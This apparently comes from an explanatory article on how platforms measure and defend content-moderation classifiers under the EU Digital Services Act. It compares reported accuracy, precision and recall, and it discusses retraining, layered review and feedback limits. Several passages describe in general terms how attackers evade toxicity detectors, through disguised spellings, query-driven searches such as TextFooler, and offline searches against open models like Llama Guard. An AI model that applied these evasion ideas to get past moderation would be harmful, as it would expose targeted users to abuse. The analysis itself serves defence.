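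Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format, which cover July to December 2025. These are some of the figures that platforms gave for their own systems, which moderate images and videos as well as text:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
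| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's figures show that accuracy tells us little when violations are rare. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and the system caught almost none of that content. A system that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. Facebook's 100% accuracy must be rounded, since a recall of 52% means its system missed nearly half of the violating content.

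These numbers can't be used to rank the platforms, because each chose its own method. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, note that the rules don't define "accuracy". A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions it did not reverse after a complaint, and would then improve its score by granting fewer complaints. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* quotes a 2019 expert report, commissioned by Facebook, that advised against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy.

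The denominator of an error rate matters just as much. Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. On the invented platform, before anyone disguised a post, wrongly flagged posts made up 1% of all posts but 52% of flagged ones. Someone whose post was removed would want to know what share of removals were wrong.

None of the published measures that Trujillo and colleagues compare reports performance under attack. Recall can still reflect real evasion if people carefully label a random sample of live posts. An old test set won't contain new disguises. If another classifier does the labelling, the same disguise may fool both systems, and the report won't count the missed post. This is a practical concern because Meta says it has begun using AI to help measure how much violating content its platforms carry.

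Careful sampling takes a lot of moderators' time. On the invented platform, the 22,600 missed posts are among 9.8 million that the detector did not flag. A moderator who read 10,000 of these at random would expect to find about 23 toxic ones, too few to estimate precisely how many the detector missed and far too few to compare languages or types of disguise.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a check that takes less work because it uses records platforms already have. Each removal that a platform reverses on the original evidence is an error it has admitted, so the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promised an error rate of at most 3%, removed a million posts and later reversed 47,000 of those removals. Even if a third of the reversals were goodwill gestures or mistakes, about 31,300 errors would remain, more than the 30,000 allowed.

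User reports set a similar upper limit on recall. If the invented platform removed the 77,400 toxic posts it caught, and moderators then confirmed and removed 5,000 missed ones that users reported, its recall could be at most 77,400 / 82,400 = 94%. The true figure is 77.4%, so the limit is loose, but it would refute a claim of 98%. The reports can't prove that a system works well, because few reports may mean only that few users bothered to report. Reviewers who share the detector's misunderstanding of a rule will also fail to confirm real errors. The proposal is still purely theoretical, and it needs a target set in advance, which the DSA doesn't require.

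Even the required disclosures were incomplete in the first round. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the new format allows consistency checks against the DSA's public database of individual moderation decisions. Those checks now reveal large mismatches. YouTube's report lists 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content under its own rules, while the database lists 170,000.

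The format is an improvement on earlier reporting, in which many platforms gave no clear method for their statistics, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). The second round of reports, for January to June 2026, was due by the end of August.

### Layered review, retraining and less feedback

Adding moderators helps against evasion only if they read user reports or random samples of low-scoring posts as well as flagged posts. A successfully disguised post gets a low score, so it never enters the queue of flagged posts. People can often read disguised text that a detector misses, and a moderator who sees the whole conversation can recognise an insult that looks harmless alone.

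A second detector would scan every post, but its value depends on whether its mistakes differ from the first detector's. If it caught half of the 12,600 posts that evaded the first detector through disguise, 6,300 would remain. If the same disguises worked on it, it would catch none of them and could still add up to 99,000 false alarms at the same 1% rate. Human review also costs money, and Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have been cutting their moderation staff since 2024. With limited staff, random samples and reports from the people targeted seem a better use of reviewers' time than a longer queue of flagged posts.

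Platforms can retrain their detectors on the disguises that moderators find. Retraining on ToxicTrap's output greatly reduced that attack's success, but retraining works less well against people who can change tactics. A platform can retrain only on disguises that someone noticed, so its new training data omit the most successful ones. Retraining can also increase false alarms if the added examples teach the detector to treat unusual spelling as abuse, which would particularly affect people who write in dialect.

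Because of these risks, a site should test each new version before release on ordinary posts, on dialect and reclaimed terms, and on disguises kept out of the training data. It should also record the version and recheck its threshold. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective as slurs and coded language changed, but it didn't number the versions, so sites couldn't tell whether a change in their results came from their users or from the model.

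A site can slow the search for evasions by giving users less feedback. It can hide the score, limit the number of rewrites and delay its decision, all of which would hamper an attack like TextFooler. But feedback also helps people who simply wrote in anger. In a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, which Jigsaw cites, 40% of users changed their comment after a warning. In a separate study by OpenWeb, 44.7% of those who edited their comment replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6% rewrote it entirely. Not all of these edits were necessarily improvements, since someone who replaces an offensive word may be disguising it.

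Secrecy also has limits that a site can't control. Under the DSA, a platform that restricts a post has to give reasons and disclose any use of automation, so the author learns at least the outcome, which can be enough for an attack that needs only the label. If the site uses an open model such as Llama Guard, an attacker can download it and search for evasions without sending the site any queries. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use open models with fixed versions so that outsiders can check the results, but the same openness gives attackers white-box access.

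A reasonable compromise is to tell commenters which rule a post seems to break and let them rewrite it once, without showing a score. This keeps most of the benefit for people willing to reword a comment, while hiding the small score changes that make an attacker's automated search efficient. It won't stop someone who already knows a spelling that gets past the classifier.
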